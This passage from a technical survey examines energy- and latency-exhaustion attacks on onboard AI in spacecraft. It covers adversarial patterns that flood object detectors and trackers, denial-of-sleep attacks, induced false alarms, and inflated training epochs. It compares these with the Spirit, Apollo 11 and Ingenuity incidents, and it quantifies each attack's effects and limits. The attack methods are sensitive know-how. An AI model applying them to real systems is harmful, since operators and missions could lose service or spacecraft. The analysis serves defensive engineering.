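| Average tracking time per frame | 3.27 ms | 139.90 ms |
| Total time that 99% of frames stay within | 41.4 ms | 190.9 ms |
| Frames that take more than 50 ms | 0% | 100% |

Tracking took 43 times as long, but the whole system took only about 4.5 times as long, because the detector's running time did not grow with the number of tracks. SlowTrack's designers had reported much larger average slowdowns of 453.8 times for tracking and 28.4 times for the whole system. This gap is another sign that a slowdown measured on one system is a poor predictor of the slowdown on another. In the SlowTrack designers' driving simulator, about 95% of attacked cars crashed, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks.

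The attack worked on six of the seven videos that Gu and colleagues tried. On the seventh, which showed a crowded scene with about 41 tracks, memory use grew by only a fifth and running time by 6%.

Gu and colleagues set no limit on how much the attack could change each frame. The attack needed 220 rounds of calculation for every pair of frames, so an attacker could hardly compute it live on a satellite's own computer. It also cut the tracker's accuracy from about 57 to 1 out of 100 on a standard score that counts missed objects, false objects and confused identities, so an operator who looked at the output would notice something was wrong.

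### Detectors that don't need NMS

Some recent detectors are trained to draw only one box per object, so they don't need NMS. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 work this way, as does RT-DETR, which always makes 300 predictions per image. False objects cannot slow such a detector, but they can still slow the tracker that receives them.

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, designed an attack for this case. A detector reports a box only if its confidence *c* exceeds a threshold, here 0.25. Like sponge poisoning, TrackFlood replaces a plain count, here of reported boxes, with a smooth estimate. Each box contributes

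w = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−50(c − 0.25)))

For the two YOLO detectors, the attack changes the image to raise a sum over the boxes. A box with a confidence of 0.24 adds 0.38 to the sum, one with 0.26 adds 0.62, and one with 0.90 adds almost 1. For RT-DETR, the attack pushes the confidence of all 300 predictions above the threshold. In both cases, it also spreads the boxes across the image so the tracker is less likely to treat several as one object.

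The team calculated one fixed pattern for each detector and size of change in pixel values, which range from 0 to 255. They tested the patterns on 593 new frames of driving video on a Jetson AGX Orin. The detectors' own running time stayed within 1% of normal. The table shows how much longer YOLOv10 and each tracker took together, and how often they missed a deadline of 33 milliseconds, the time between frames at 30 frames per second.

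| Tracker | Changes of up to 8 levels | Deadlines missed | Changes of up to 32 levels | Deadlines missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 1.47 times | 0% | 6.90 times | 62% |
| OC-SORT | 2.11 times | 0% | 13.54 times | 100% |
| Deep OC-SORT | 2.12 times | 0% | 13.15 times | 100% |
| BoT-SORT | 1.57 times | 0% | 8.21 times | 95% |
| BoT-SORT with correction for camera motion | 1.14 times | 12% | 3.30 times | 100% |

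With the smaller changes, which people can hardly see, only the tracker that corrects for camera motion missed any deadlines. The attack caused few of these misses. The correction takes so long that the system missed 7% of its deadlines even when changes of up to 4 levels slowed it by only 1%. The pattern was the same with the other two detectors. The larger changes caused severe delays, but Gu and colleagues treat them as a stress test rather than a realistic hidden attack.

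A faster AI accelerator would not remove this bottleneck, because the tracker ran on the Jetson's CPU. Many of the false objects were things a car's software could ignore, such as chairs and umbrellas, so filtering by object type would weaken the attack on a car. The same filter would not remove any false objects from the output of a detector that looks only for ships, because it would label them all as ships.

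### Ships, aircraft and debris seen from orbit

The survey by Gu and colleagues compares 13 attacks on detectors, trackers and related systems, and lists no tests on satellite images or flight hardware. The closest link to spacecraft is that the SlowTrack and TrackFlood tests used the same type of board as Goudemant and colleagues' detector for damaged buildings, but at full power rather than the detector's 30 watts. A satellite that limits the board's power would probably take longer to process each image, with or without an attack.

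An attacker on the ground faces a problem of scale. The fixed patterns in Phantom Sponges and TrackFlood cover the whole image, and nobody can repaint a whole landscape. A smaller patch has sides of

length on the ground = pixels along one side × metres per pixel

At 5 metres per pixel, a patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers 250 by 250 metres, about the area of nine football pitches. A sharper camera makes the attacker's task easier. At half a metre per pixel, the same patch measures only 25 by 25 metres and would fit on an airfield's apron, though a patch hidden among ships at sea would have to float.

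A patch of this size probably can't overload NMS. It fills about 0.6% of a 640-by-640-pixel image. If YOLOv8 spreads its 8,000 candidate boxes evenly, only about 49 are centred on the patch. Even if all 49 passed the filter, NMS would need just 1,176 extra comparisons between them, plus some with the boxes around real objects. A patch can also influence boxes beyond its edges, so this is a rough estimate, not an upper limit.

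Other physical methods suit cars better than satellites. SlowPerception, an attack that projects patterns into a car's view, delayed the car's software by an average of 2.5 seconds. A projector could hardly outshine sunlight over an area large enough for a satellite to see. *Phantom Sponges* suggests a translucent patch on the camera lens, which would affect every image, but an attacker would have to attach it to a satellite before launch.

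Malicious software between the camera and the detector could alter the whole image. This could matter more for a satellite than for a car, because satellite images are often much larger than a detector's input and the software has to cut them into tiles. An image of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels needs 256 tiles of 640 by 640. If an attack added half a second of NMS time to each tile, the upper limit from EVADE's results for YOLOv8 on a CPU, the image would take an extra 128 seconds. A patch on the ground would affect only one tile, or up to four if it lay where tiles meet.

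Attacks on trackers apply only to spacecraft that follow objects through a series of images. Most satellites that photograph the Earth pass over too quickly for this. At CogniSAT-6's ground speed of 7.5 km per second, a camera pointing straight down at a 10 km long scene would see a given point for about 1.3 seconds. At 30 frames per second, it would capture 40 frames, enough to fill a tracker's 30-frame memory. At one frame per second, false tracks would have almost no time to build up.

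A satellite that turns to film a port, or a spacecraft that watches debris or approaches another object, may keep the same scene in view for minutes. That could give false tracks enough time to fill the memory, as they did in the SlowTrack tests. The attacker would still need a way to put false objects into the images.

Real objects can cause the same overload. A busy port may contain hundreds of ships, and a collision in orbit can produce a cloud of fragments that a debris tracker has to follow one by one. Engineers therefore need to test the software on the most crowded scenes it may have to process, even if they expect no attack. The processing time for those scenes is also a better baseline for judging an attack than the time for an average image.

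## Forcing the same computation again and again

A spacecraft's computer can run out of time or energy even if each computation costs exactly what its designers planned, because it may have to perform too many of them. The energy that a task uses in a day is

daily energy = number of runs × energy per run

Sponge examples and false objects raise the energy per run. An attacker can instead raise the number of runs, which doesn't require a chip that skips zeros or a detector that slows down in crowded scenes. This is similar to taking down a website with a flood of requests, but on a spacecraft the extra runs may start on board, where a filter on incoming requests can't count them.

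Most of the measurements come from battery-powered devices on the ground. The one well-documented case in space, the 2004 fault of the Mars rover Spirit, was an accident.

### Devices that cannot sleep

An early example is the wireless thermometer in *The Resurrecting Duckling* (Stajano and Anderson, 1999), which sends its reading to nearby devices that ask for it. To save its battery, it sleeps most of the time and turns on its receiver only every few seconds or minutes. An attacker can keep it awake until the battery is empty by repeatedly sending legitimate requests for the temperature. Stajano and Anderson called this "sleep deprivation torture". They considered it more powerful than overloading a processor, because an overload ends when the attacker stops, while a device with an empty battery stays disabled. Sensor network researchers call the attack denial of sleep. *Wireless sensor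 network denial of sleep attack* describes it as an attack on power management that reduces a device's chances to enter a low-power state.

A satellite recharges its battery in sunlight, so an attacker usually has to keep the extra load above what the solar panels can spare for as long as the effect is meant to last. A probe that runs on a single battery charge is more like the thermometer, because it can't replace the energy an attack uses.

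In 2004, Martin, Hsiao and colleagues, in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Battery-powered Mobile Computers*, calculated how much battery life such an attack could cost. If a device is active for a share *D* of the time and draws *R* times as much power when active as when asleep, its battery life relative to permanent sleep is

relative battery life = 1 ÷ (1 − D + R × D)

For the handheld computers of the time, *R* ranged from 30 to 280, and a typical *D* was 0.0035, or about ten 30-second uses a day. An attacker who keeps the device active raises *D* to 1. Martin and colleagues concluded that this could shorten battery life by a factor of 30 to 280, but that range compares the attacked device with one that always sleeps. Compared with normal use, where *D* is 0.0035, the same formula gives a factor of about 27 to 142.

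An attack that keeps a device awake raises its average power use less if the device is already active much of the time. If a satellite's computer uses 30 times as much power when on as when asleep (*R* = 30) and is normally on for 10.5% of each orbit, keeping it on all the time multiplies its average power use by 7.4.

The team also measured the power draw of a notebook and a handheld computer under three attacks. The table compares each device's power draw under attack with its draw when idle or, for the animated picture, when showing a still version.

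| Attack | Notebook | Handheld |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated log-in attempts with a wrong password | 1.15 times | 1.3 times |
| An animated picture whose frames are all identical | 1.8 times | 2.7 times |
| A program that keeps reading and writing memory | 2.2 times | 2.8 times |

These increases are far below the calculated ones because the devices were idle rather than asleep beforehand. The animated picture looked still, so the user had no sign that the device kept redrawing it. Martin and colleagues expected victims to blame a worn-out battery.

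Recent tests on edge AI devices mostly concern attacks that add work to each inference, but some also show the effect on a computer's idle time. *Event Burst Trigger* (2026) plants a hidden response to a particular trigger in a spiking object detector and measures the effect on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia module. With the trigger present, minimum CPU use rose from 53% to 75%, so the processor stayed busier between inferences. On phone processors, *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reports battery consumption of 14 to 21% from an attack on activation sparsity.

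Repetition alone doesn't make a very small increase in energy use important. At one inference per second, the fixed pattern that Raptis and Stratigopoulos tested on spiking networks would add only about 7 watt-hours a year to the gesture network's energy use. To matter on a spacecraft, an attack has to repeat a computation that uses more energy or repeat it far more often than planned.

### False alarms

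Many low-power systems leave a small detector on all the time and start an expensive follow-up only when it reports something. *Uncertainty-triggered wake-up enables energy-efficient, error-resilient edge AI with memristor front ends* (2026) gives the probability that an input starts the follow-up as

p = π × p₁ + (1 − π) × p₂

An input starts the follow-up with probability *p* = π*p*₁ + (1 − π)*p*₂, where π is the share of inputs that contain a real event, *p*₁ is the probability that a real event starts the follow-up, and *p*₂ is the probability that an ordinary input does. The average energy per input is the detector's energy plus *p* times the follow-up's energy. The paper, which studies chip design rather than attacks, found that lowering the detector's supply voltage saved energy only up to a point, after which the extra wake-ups used more energy than the detector saved.

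Suppose a satellite looks for wildfires, and 1% of its images show one. Its detector recognises 95% of fires and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other images. Then *p*, the share of images that trigger a follow-up, is 2.9%, and two thirds of the follow-ups are false alarms even before an attack. If an attacker raises the false-alarm rate to 30%, *p* rises to 30.7%, which means about ten times as many follow-ups.

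On a satellite, a follow-up can include turning the spacecraft and running the camera as well as computing. Suppose turning and imaging take an extra 20 watts for 90 seconds, and a 15-watt processor then works for a minute. Each false alarm uses 0.75 watt-hours. One false alarm per orbit, or about 15 a day, uses about 11 watt-hours a day, equivalent to a constant load of about half a watt. That is a noticeable share of a power budget of a few watts. The satellite may also photograph a false target instead of a real one.

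Designers can reduce false alarms by making the detector less sensitive. *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable for Local Voice-and-Vision Inference* (2025) describes a battery-powered wearable whose designers did this for its spoken wake word. They accepted more missed words because a user can repeat the word, while a false trigger wastes power. This trade is harder to justify on a satellite that watches for fires, because a missed fire may burn for hours before the next pass.

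A pattern on the ground could cause a false alarm on a single satellite in low orbit at most a few times a day, while malicious software between the camera and the detector could cause one with every image.

False alarms can also delay other users of a shared computer. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) attacked a cascade with the small model on a local device and the large one in the cloud. The attack altered inputs to look doubtful, so the cascade sent more requests to the cloud even though users made no more than before. If the cloud service is close to capacity, a small increase in its workload can cause long delays for everyone.

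A standard formula from queueing theory explains why. If jobs arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the average time from arrival to completion is

T = s ÷ (1 − u)

where *s* is the average processing time and *u* is the share of time that the processor is busy. With 10-second jobs and a processor that is busy 80% of the time, a job takes 50 seconds on average. If false alarms raise the figure to 95%, it takes 200 seconds. The workload has grown by less than a fifth, but the delay has quadrupled. A satellite whose instruments share one processor for follow-up analysis could face the same problem, though *GateDrain* tested a link between ground devices and a cloud service.

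### Failed attempts

Software often repeats a computation that has failed. On a spacecraft this makes sense, because a radiation strike may spoil one attempt and leave the next unharmed. If each attempt fails with probability *q*, independently of the others, and the software keeps trying until one succeeds, the average number of attempts is

1 ÷ (1 − q)

With a 5% failure rate, the software needs 1.05 attempts on average. If an attacker raises the rate to 90%, the software needs an average of ten, and if every attempt fails, it never stops retrying.

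The last case is the realistic one for a neural network that reruns on the same stored image. It performs the same arithmetic each time, so an image that makes it fail a quality check once will do so every time. Taking a new image may help, but it uses more energy and may come too late. With a limit of three attempts, the worst case is three times the planned work. These figures follow from the assumed failure rates, and the danger on a real mission depends on how its software handles failures.

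### Retraining on board

Training is an attractive target because it repeats the same computation by design. Thummala and colleagues suggest that an attacker with access to the command and data handling (C&DH) system, or malicious software on board, could raise the number of epochs until the run overloads the computer or drains the battery.

Thummala and colleagues did not test an attack that changes the number of training epochs. The malware in their experiment changed the learning rate, another training setting, so changing the number of epochs would probably need no more access. The attack also requires a spacecraft that trains models on board. Few do now, but Thummala and colleagues expect onboard training to become standard over the coming decades.

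Suppose a satellite retrains a small network on 5,000 images, and each image takes 0.3 joules per training pass. One epoch then uses 1,500 joules, or 0.42 watt-hours. The table shows the total energy and how long a 15-watt processor takes to use it.

| Epochs | Energy | Time at 15 watts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.2 Wh | 17 minutes |
| 100 | 42 Wh | 2.8 hours |
| 1,000 | 417 Wh | 28 hours |
| 10,000 | 4,167 Wh | 11.6 days |

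The total energy used grows with the number of epochs, but the processor never draws more than 15 watts. In one 95-minute orbit, it uses about 24 watt-hours and completes 57 epochs, whether the attacker has requested 1,000 or a million. Requesting more epochs therefore prolongs the drain without speeding it up. An operator who stops the run after one orbit limits the loss to about 24 watt-hours.

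*AegisMCP* (2025) found the same relationship between time and energy when it compared intrusion detection programs on a small Intel computer. All of them averaged about 21 to 23.5 watts, and the energy each used depended mainly on how long it ran.

Raising the epoch count doesn't always lengthen a training run, because the software often stops when the error on a separate set of images no longer falls. The attacker would have to disable that check too. An attacker without command access might instead use altered images to trigger one run of normal length after another, if the satellite retrains automatically when its data appear to have changed.

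Repeated training can also wear out memory, which can't be restored the way sunlight recharges a drained battery. Thummala and colleagues compare EEPROM, which uses little power but tolerates a limited number of rewrites, with solid-state drives, which tolerate more rewrites but draw more power when reading and writing. They consider EEPROM less exposed to resource exhaustion because it mostly holds data that rarely change. That advantage would disappear if software saved a new set of model parameters there after every epoch.

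### Spirit's restarts

NASA's rover Spirit landed on Mars on 4 January 2004. On 21 January, its 18th Martian day, or sol, it stopped sending normal data. In *The Mars Rover Spirit FLASH Anomaly*, Reeves and Neilson describe how they and their colleagues at JPL found the cause.

Spirit stored its data in flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. Each time the computer started, a commercial software library built a list in working memory of the stored files. The list also included deleted files, so it grew as the mission went on. One incorrect setting allowed the library to take all the free working memory. Another caused the system to silently suspend any task whose request for memory failed.

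On sol 18, Spirit's memory ran out. A program that monitored the software's health found a suspended task, treated it as a severe error and restarted the computer. By early on sol 19, the rover was probably in a continuous loop of restarts. After each one, the library read the same files, built the same list and filled the memory again.

Spirit was already designed to switch between copies of its flight software at each restart in case one was damaged, but this didn't help because every copy read the same flash memory. The software also waited between restarts, for 15 minutes, then another 15, then an hour, so that engineers could send commands. In Spaceflight Now's *Reconstructing Spirit's hopeful road to recovery* (2004), mission manager Jennifer Trosper counts 77 restarts over two nights. At three every 90 minutes, that would take about 38 hours. The Los Angeles Times' *Rover Has Spirit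 but Not Enough Memory* puts the total at more than 130 before engineers regained control.

The battery ran down mainly because Spirit couldn't shut down. Its shutdown routine had to wait until the file system was idle, but the suspended task still held a lock on the file system. The routine had no time limit, so it kept waiting and the electronics stayed on overnight. On sol 20, engineers received data showing that the rover was warmer and its battery lower than expected. They commanded a shutdown and, 50 minutes later, asked for a short radio signal. Spirit sent it, which meant that the rover was still on. Trosper recalls going through this sequence three times. The team also had two Mars orbiters turn off their radio beacons so that Spirit wouldn't use energy transmitting to them at night.

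That night, the software detected low power and tried to shut the rover down, but this failed too. Before dawn, a separate battery-protection circuit disconnected the batteries, and the electronics finally turned off. Sunlight on the solar panels woke the rover at about nine in the morning.

The engineers regained control with a command that bypassed the normal software and told Spirit to start without using its flash memory. Spirit then created an empty file system in working memory, started normally and shut down when told to. The setting was lost whenever the power went off, so the engineers had to resend the command each day. On sol 32 they erased the flash memory and rebuilt its file system, and normal science resumed on sol 33. A software update in April made Spirit enter the flash-free mode automatically after repeated restarts and limited the wait before shutdown.

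During the fault, Spirit's computer stayed on when it should have been asleep, but it did no unusually demanding work. Stajano and Anderson had described the same problem for the thermometer. A restart also can't fix a fault whose cause remains in storage. An attacker could try to exploit this by storing one damaged model file or image that crashes the software each time the software loads it. Whether that would work on a given satellite depends on what its software reads when it starts.

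### Why not simply switch it off?

An attacker with C&DH access can usually turn the payload off, so forcing it to repeat work makes sense only if doing so has some other advantage. It might be harder to detect, require less access or be easier to deny.

A long training run is less conspicuous than a dead payload, but an attacker who wants to stay hidden can do less damage. The run of 1,000 epochs lasts 28 hours, during which a satellite in low orbit normally contacts the ground several times. Operators who check the satellite's temperature and battery charge could notice the change, as Spirit's engineers did. Raising the count from 10 epochs to only 30 would be much easier to miss, but it would add only about 8 watt-hours to each run. That would do little harm unless the satellite retrained often or had almost no energy to spare. Martin and colleagues also wrote a program that ran only when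 the processor would otherwise be idle, so it didn't slow the user's other programs. On a spacecraft, such a program would still show up in the energy balance.

Limited access is a better reason to force repeated computation. A customer who rents time on a shared payload may be able to start jobs but not to switch off the satellite. That customer could submit endless training runs, or data that cause repeated follow-ups, without ever reaching C&DH. In Martin and colleagues' tests with an animated picture, the attacker likewise supplied only data to an unmodified program. However, the satellite can normally cut power to a payload, so the payload's other customers are at greater risk than the satellite. Stajano and Anderson's general defence, reserving a share of the resource for the most important task, would also limit the harm to those customers.

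The evidence is mixed on whether an attacker could plausibly deny responsibility. Spirit's operators first blamed the lost signal on bad weather at a ground station in Australia, then considered antenna and radio faults. An attacker could benefit from similar confusion. But the team returned Spirit to normal operation within two weeks and traced the fault to particular settings, even though at first they couldn't read the rover's recorded data. Investigators who found an epoch count of 1,000 would know what had drained the battery, but they might not be able to tell whether someone had set it on purpose, because a typing error would leave the same number in the file.

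## When extra work becomes a lost service or a lost spacecraft

Extra computation harms a mission only when it uses time or energy that the spacecraft can't spare. Part of a program may run ten times as long as usual without affecting the mission. But on Apollo 11, a computer raised alarms during the Moon landing when its tasks took less than a fifth longer than usual. Engineers therefore need to know both how much time and energy an attack can use and how much the spacecraft can spare.

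### From one slow stage to a missed deadline

Onboard analysis usually runs in stages, such as preparing an image, passing it through a network and sorting the results. Suppose all the stages together normally take a time *T*, and one of them accounts for a share *f* of it. If an attack makes that stage take *A* times as long, and the stages run one after another, the new total is

(1 − f)T + A × fT = T × [1 + f(A − 1)]

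The whole analysis therefore slows down by

end-to-end factor = 1 + f(A − 1)

With *f* = 0.2 and *A* = 10, the factor is 2.8. A system whose deadline is three times its normal running time still finishes in time. Gu and colleagues, who give this formula in their survey, rearrange it to find the amplification at which a result misses its deadline *D*:

A > 1 + (D/T − 1) ÷ f

In the example, the attack would have to slow the stage down by a factor of more than 11. If the stage took up half the normal running time, a factor of more than 5 would be enough, so the tenfold attack would succeed. SlowTrack slowed a tracker by a factor of 453.8 but the whole system by only 28.4. The formula accounts for this gap if the tracker normally takes about 6% of the running time.

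Real systems can depart from the formula in either direction. CogniSAT-6 starts to swing back while it analyses its look-ahead image, so a second of extra analysis may delay the next picture by less than a second. An attacker may also be able to choose which stages run. AESOP, an attack on systems that combine several models, increased the number of operations by a factor of 2,407 by steering inputs along the path that required the most computation. Targeting only the most vulnerable model increased it by a factor of 117.

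Many systems also limit the extra work, for example by capping the length of a language model's output, but these limits are often generous. Gu and colleagues cite a study of 1,455 public translation models, 1,370 of which had limits of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs.

If a system has a time limit, a late result is lost. When AESOP attacked a system with limited queues and confidence thresholds, the system had to either process far fewer inputs or discard 96.7% of its data. Discarding data keeps the computer within its limits, but for a satellite that looks for wildfires, a discarded image may be as bad as a late one.

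A large slowdown ratio may only mean that the normal case was very fast. DeepSloth, the attack on early exits, raised the response time of a network split between a device and the cloud to about 11 milliseconds on each of two image collections. That was about 22 times the normal time for one collection but only 1.5 times for the other, because the network normally sent more of the second collection's images to the cloud. A system with a 20-millisecond deadline would still meet it in both cases.

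Small delays can build up when new images keep arriving. Suppose a camera delivers an image every 10 seconds and the analysis takes 6 seconds. An attack that doubles this to 12 seconds leaves 2 seconds of unfinished work per image, so 30 attacked images create a backlog of 60 seconds. When the attack stops, the computer recovers only 4 seconds per image, so it needs another 150 seconds to catch up. A test on one image would measure the 6-second delay but not the backlog, which is most of the harm.

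The delay can also spread to other programs on the same processor. GateDrain, the attack that sends more requests from local devices to a cloud service, raised demand on the service by a factor of 2.16. The time within which 99% of ordinary users' requests finished grew by a factor of 2.26 to 12.8, depending on how the requests arrived. If a spacecraft runs navigation software on the same processor as a model, a slow model could delay navigation too.

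### Apollo 11's overload alarms

The lunar module's computer ran out of time in this way on 20 July 1969, when several programs had to share one processor. It raised five alarms, with codes 1201 or 1202, during the descent to the Moon. The overload was accidental and the computer ran no AI, but engineers later worked out how much spare processing time it had and how much it lost. The MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms* (1969) explains the alarms in a letter to NASA dated 15 days after the landing.

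The main navigation and guidance program started a new run every two seconds, whether or not the last one had finished. Its engineers had insisted that the computer tolerate an unexpected loss of about 10% of its time during the landing. The rendezvous radar, which the crew would need later to return to the command module, took about 15%. Its switch was in a position that gave two angle converters a signal they couldn't follow, so they sent a constant stream of pulses to the computer. Each converter could send 6,400 pulses per second, and the computer spent one memory cycle of 11.72 microseconds on each:

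2 × 6,400 × 11.72 microseconds = 0.15 seconds lost per second

Eyles, who had programmed the landing software, puts the loss at about 13% in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* (2004). A 15% loss makes a task take 1 ÷ 0.85 = 1.18 times as long, compared with 1.11 times for the 10% loss that the engineers had allowed for. If the landing programs needed exactly 90% of each two-second cycle, a 15% loss would have given them only 1.7 seconds to do 1.8 seconds of work, leaving about a tenth of a second of work unfinished in every cycle.

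The unfinished runs piled up, and each one held part of the computer's working memory. The computer had room for eight jobs at once, and five of them could also have an area for vector calculations. When a program needed space and none was free, the computer raised an alarm and restarted its software. The restart cleared the queue and resumed only the jobs the programmers had marked as essential, from points they had chosen in advance. Navigation and engine control continued, but extra displays the astronauts had requested disappeared until they requested them again.

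These restarts helped because the backlog was in working memory, whereas Spirit's computer read the same faulty file system after every restart. But they didn't stop the radar from taking more computer time, and the last three alarms came within about 40 seconds. According to the MIT letter, restarting can cure a temporary overload, but a permanent one is very dangerous. An attacker who keeps sending difficult inputs would create a permanent overload.

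In *Apollo 11 Program Alarms*, Adler (1998), another of the programmers, remembers a different cause: the computer kept scheduling jobs to process radar data that didn't exist. The 1969 letter is the better source on this point because engineers wrote it within weeks of the landing and its calculation accounts for the lost time without any such jobs.

The alarms also distracted the crew. Eyles quotes Neil Armstrong's account that the alarms kept most of the astronauts' attention inside the cabin, so they couldn't study the landing site. A restart that saves the essential programs can still distract the people who depend on the computer.

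Preflight tests had missed the problem. The crew's checklist told them to put the radar switch in that position, but Martin (1994) writes in *Apollo 11* that the switch in the training equipment was never connected to a real computer. Some engineers knew how the radar behaved and others knew what a 15% loss of computing time would do, but the two groups had not shared what they knew. The 10% margin came from simulations of known loads plus an allowance for unknown ones. An attacker would look for a load that the designers had not simulated.

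### Ingenuity's late pictures

Data with wrong timestamps can disturb a spacecraft even if its processor isn't overloaded. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* describes how this happened to the Mars helicopter Ingenuity on its sixth flight, on 22 May 2021. Ingenuity estimated its motion from measurements of its acceleration and rotation. Small errors in these measurements add up, so it also photographed the ground 30 times per second and corrected its estimate with each picture. For each one, the software read the time it was taken, predicted where rocks and ripples should appear, and compared the prediction with the picture.

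About 54 seconds into the flight, a fault lost one picture and gave all later ones the wrong times. The software therefore kept correcting errors that didn't exist. Ingenuity swung back and forth, tilting by more than 20 degrees, and its power use rose in spikes. NASA does not give the size of the timing error. Pictures at this rate are 33 milliseconds apart, so if the times were off by one picture, Ingenuity would have moved about 13 cm in that time at its planned speed of 4 metres per second.

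Ingenuity landed safely within about 5 metres of its target. Its designers had built the flight controls to tolerate large errors, including in timing. They had also programmed the helicopter to ignore the camera in the last part of the descent, so it stopped swinging and levelled out before touching down.

An attack that slows down an image network could also make a control system act on old pictures. If the software tracks each picture's age, it can allow for the delay, but if it treats each picture as new, it may make the same kind of false correction that Ingenuity did. Ingenuity's fault came from lost data, not heavy computation. It is evidence that wrong timing can disturb a flight, but it doesn't show whether an attack could cause such a fault. The spikes in Ingenuity's power use also mean that a timing fault can use extra energy outside the computer, as motors respond to the computer's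 mistakes.

### The energy of one orbit

An attack that leaves every deadline intact may still use too much energy. An illustrative small satellite makes the limits clear. It orbits the Earth in 95 minutes, and its solar panels supply 20 watts on average over the whole orbit, including the time in shadow. Its basic systems use 12 watts all the time, and a 15-watt AI computer runs for 10 minutes per orbit. The energy balance is

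20 × 95/60 − 12 × 95/60 − 15 × 10/60 = 31.7 − 19.0 − 2.5 = 10.2 watt-hours

| Use of the AI computer | Running time per orbit | Energy used by it | Energy balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 minutes | 2.5 Wh | +10.2 Wh |
| 10% more energy per inference | 10 minutes | 2.75 Wh | +9.9 Wh |
| Three times the running time | 30 minutes | 7.5 Wh | +5.2 Wh |
| Never switched off | 95 minutes | 23.75 Wh | −11.1 Wh |

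A 10% rise in energy per inference is more than sponge images cause in ordinary image classifiers, but it would use only an extra quarter of a watt-hour on this satellite. Running the computer for three times as long as planned would still leave half the energy surplus. The satellite would use more energy than it collects only if the computer ran for more than about 51 minutes, or five times as long as planned. An attacker would therefore do far better to stop this satellite's computer from switching off than to slightly raise the energy used per inference.

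The assumed figures describe a CubeSat with a generous power supply. To average 20 watts with 36 minutes of shadow, the panels must produce about 32 watts in sunlight. Sunlight in Earth orbit carries about 1,360 watts per square metre, and good solar cells convert roughly 30% of it, so the satellite needs about 0.08 square metres of cells facing the Sun. That is a third more than the area of the largest face of a 6U CubeSat, so it needs fold-out panels. The AI computer's 15 watts are near the low end of the 10 to 45 watts that EDGX gives for its STERNA computer.

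Many small satellites have much less power. If the panels supply 8 watts on average and the basic systems use 6, the same AI computer leaves a surplus of only 0.7 watt-hours per orbit. It can run for at most 12.7 minutes per orbit before the satellite uses more energy than it collects. An attack that made it run 30% longer would cause a deficit unless something switched it off.

The calculation leaves out several things that matter on a real mission. Batteries and voltage converters lose some energy, and solar panels produce less as they age or when the satellite points them away from the Sun. A full battery can't store a surplus, so ten watt-hours left over in one orbit don't help in the next. Heat may also stop the computer early, because running all the time would produce 15 watts of heat, more than half of what the largest face of a 6U satellite can shed at 27 °C.

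An average over the orbit also doesn't show when the satellite uses the energy. In 36 minutes of shadow, the basic systems take 7.2 watt-hours from the battery. An AI computer that runs throughout the shadow, and only then, takes another 9, for a total of 16.2. The energy balance over the orbit is still positive, but a 40 watt-hour battery would lose about 40% of its charge in every orbit, instead of the 24% it would lose if the computer ran for its planned 10 minutes in shadow.

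### Draining the batteries of internet satellites

Deep discharges wear out a battery even if it recharges fully each time. *Hierarchical Battery-Aware Game Algorithm for ISL Power Allocation in LEO Mega-Constellations* (2026), a paper on how internet satellites should divide their power, notes that repeated deep discharge permanently reduces a battery's capacity. A battery that fails early may force the operator to replace the whole satellite.

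STARMELT, an attack from 2023, is designed to cause this wear with ordinary internet traffic. It targets a constellation, a fleet of satellites that work as one network. Their radios normally go into a low-power sleep when they have little to send. The attacker controls many devices on the ground and has them send traffic through a chosen satellite, which keeps its radio awake. The satellite's orbit is predictable, so the attacker can calculate when it will enter the Earth's shadow and send the traffic then.

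Liu and Sun use the attack as a case study in *Temporal Risk on Satellites*. To overload the link between the ground and the satellite, the attacker needs devices in the area the satellite is passing over. To overload its links with other satellites, the attacker has to predict the traffic's routes, which keep changing as the satellites move. The attacker can make few mistakes in the time the satellite is in shadow.

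In simulation, STARMELT discharged the battery more deeply only when the satellite was in shadow, because in sunlight the solar panels covered the extra load. Repeated over 1.5 years, the attack cut the battery's effective life by up to about 76%. The size of the reduction depends on how much power the radios save when they sleep and how often the attacker can reach the same satellite.

Liu and Sun use these results to rate the risk separately for sunlight and shadow. They rate the attack's likelihood at 5 out of 5 in sunlight and 4 in shadow, but its possible harm at only 2 in sunlight and 5 in shadow. On a 25-level scale of combined risk, the attack rates 16 in sunlight and 24 in shadow. The ratings are expert judgements, but the difference between sunlight and shadow follows from the simulated battery results and a satellite's basic energy balance.

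Researchers are still concerned about such attacks. *HYDRA* (2026), a study of how many hijacked devices it would take to flood a constellation's links, lists energy draining among the known threats. Peled and colleagues tested their classification of attacks with a simulation of ICARUS, another flooding attack on constellations. Neither work reports an energy-drain attack on a real constellation.

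STARMELT attacks radios rather than AI models, but a battery wears in the same way whichever device drains it. To have a similar effect through an onboard model, an attacker would have to keep the AI computer busy during many of the roughly 8,300 times that a satellite passes through Earth's shadow in 1.5 years. Malicious software on board could do that, and so could a model altered to use more energy on every image. A pattern on the ground would not work, because the satellite rarely passes over it and an ordinary camera needs daylight to see it.

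### From a deficit to a lost spacecraft

A deficit causes harm more quickly than wear, but more safeguards protect against it. If the illustrative satellite starts with its 40 watt-hour battery full and the AI computer never switches off, the battery loses 11 watt-hours per orbit. Operators often try to keep the charge above about 70%, and it would fall below that level after roughly one orbit. The battery would be empty in less than six hours, possibly before operators could intervene through a ground station.

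Many satellites would react long before that by load shedding, which means switching off devices, least important first. An AI computer that analyses images is likely to be among the first switched off. That ends the drain and leaves the basic systems with 12.7 watt-hours to spare per orbit. The attacker has stopped the image service, but the spacecraft is safe. The same attack does more harm if the model runs on the main flight computer, which the satellite can't switch off without losing other functions.

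If load shedding doesn't stop the drain, the satellite may enter safe mode and stop all mission work, not only the AI service. The spacecraft survives, so the harm depends mainly on when safe mode begins and how long it lasts.

The spacecraft itself is lost only if the drain continues in safe mode or begins when the battery is already low. As the voltage falls, the satellite may lose control of its orientation. Its panels could then turn away from the Sun and produce less power, and its antenna could turn away from the Earth. If the radio doesn't have enough power, the operators lose contact. Sunlight may still revive the satellite, as it did the Spirit rover after a protective circuit disconnected its batteries.

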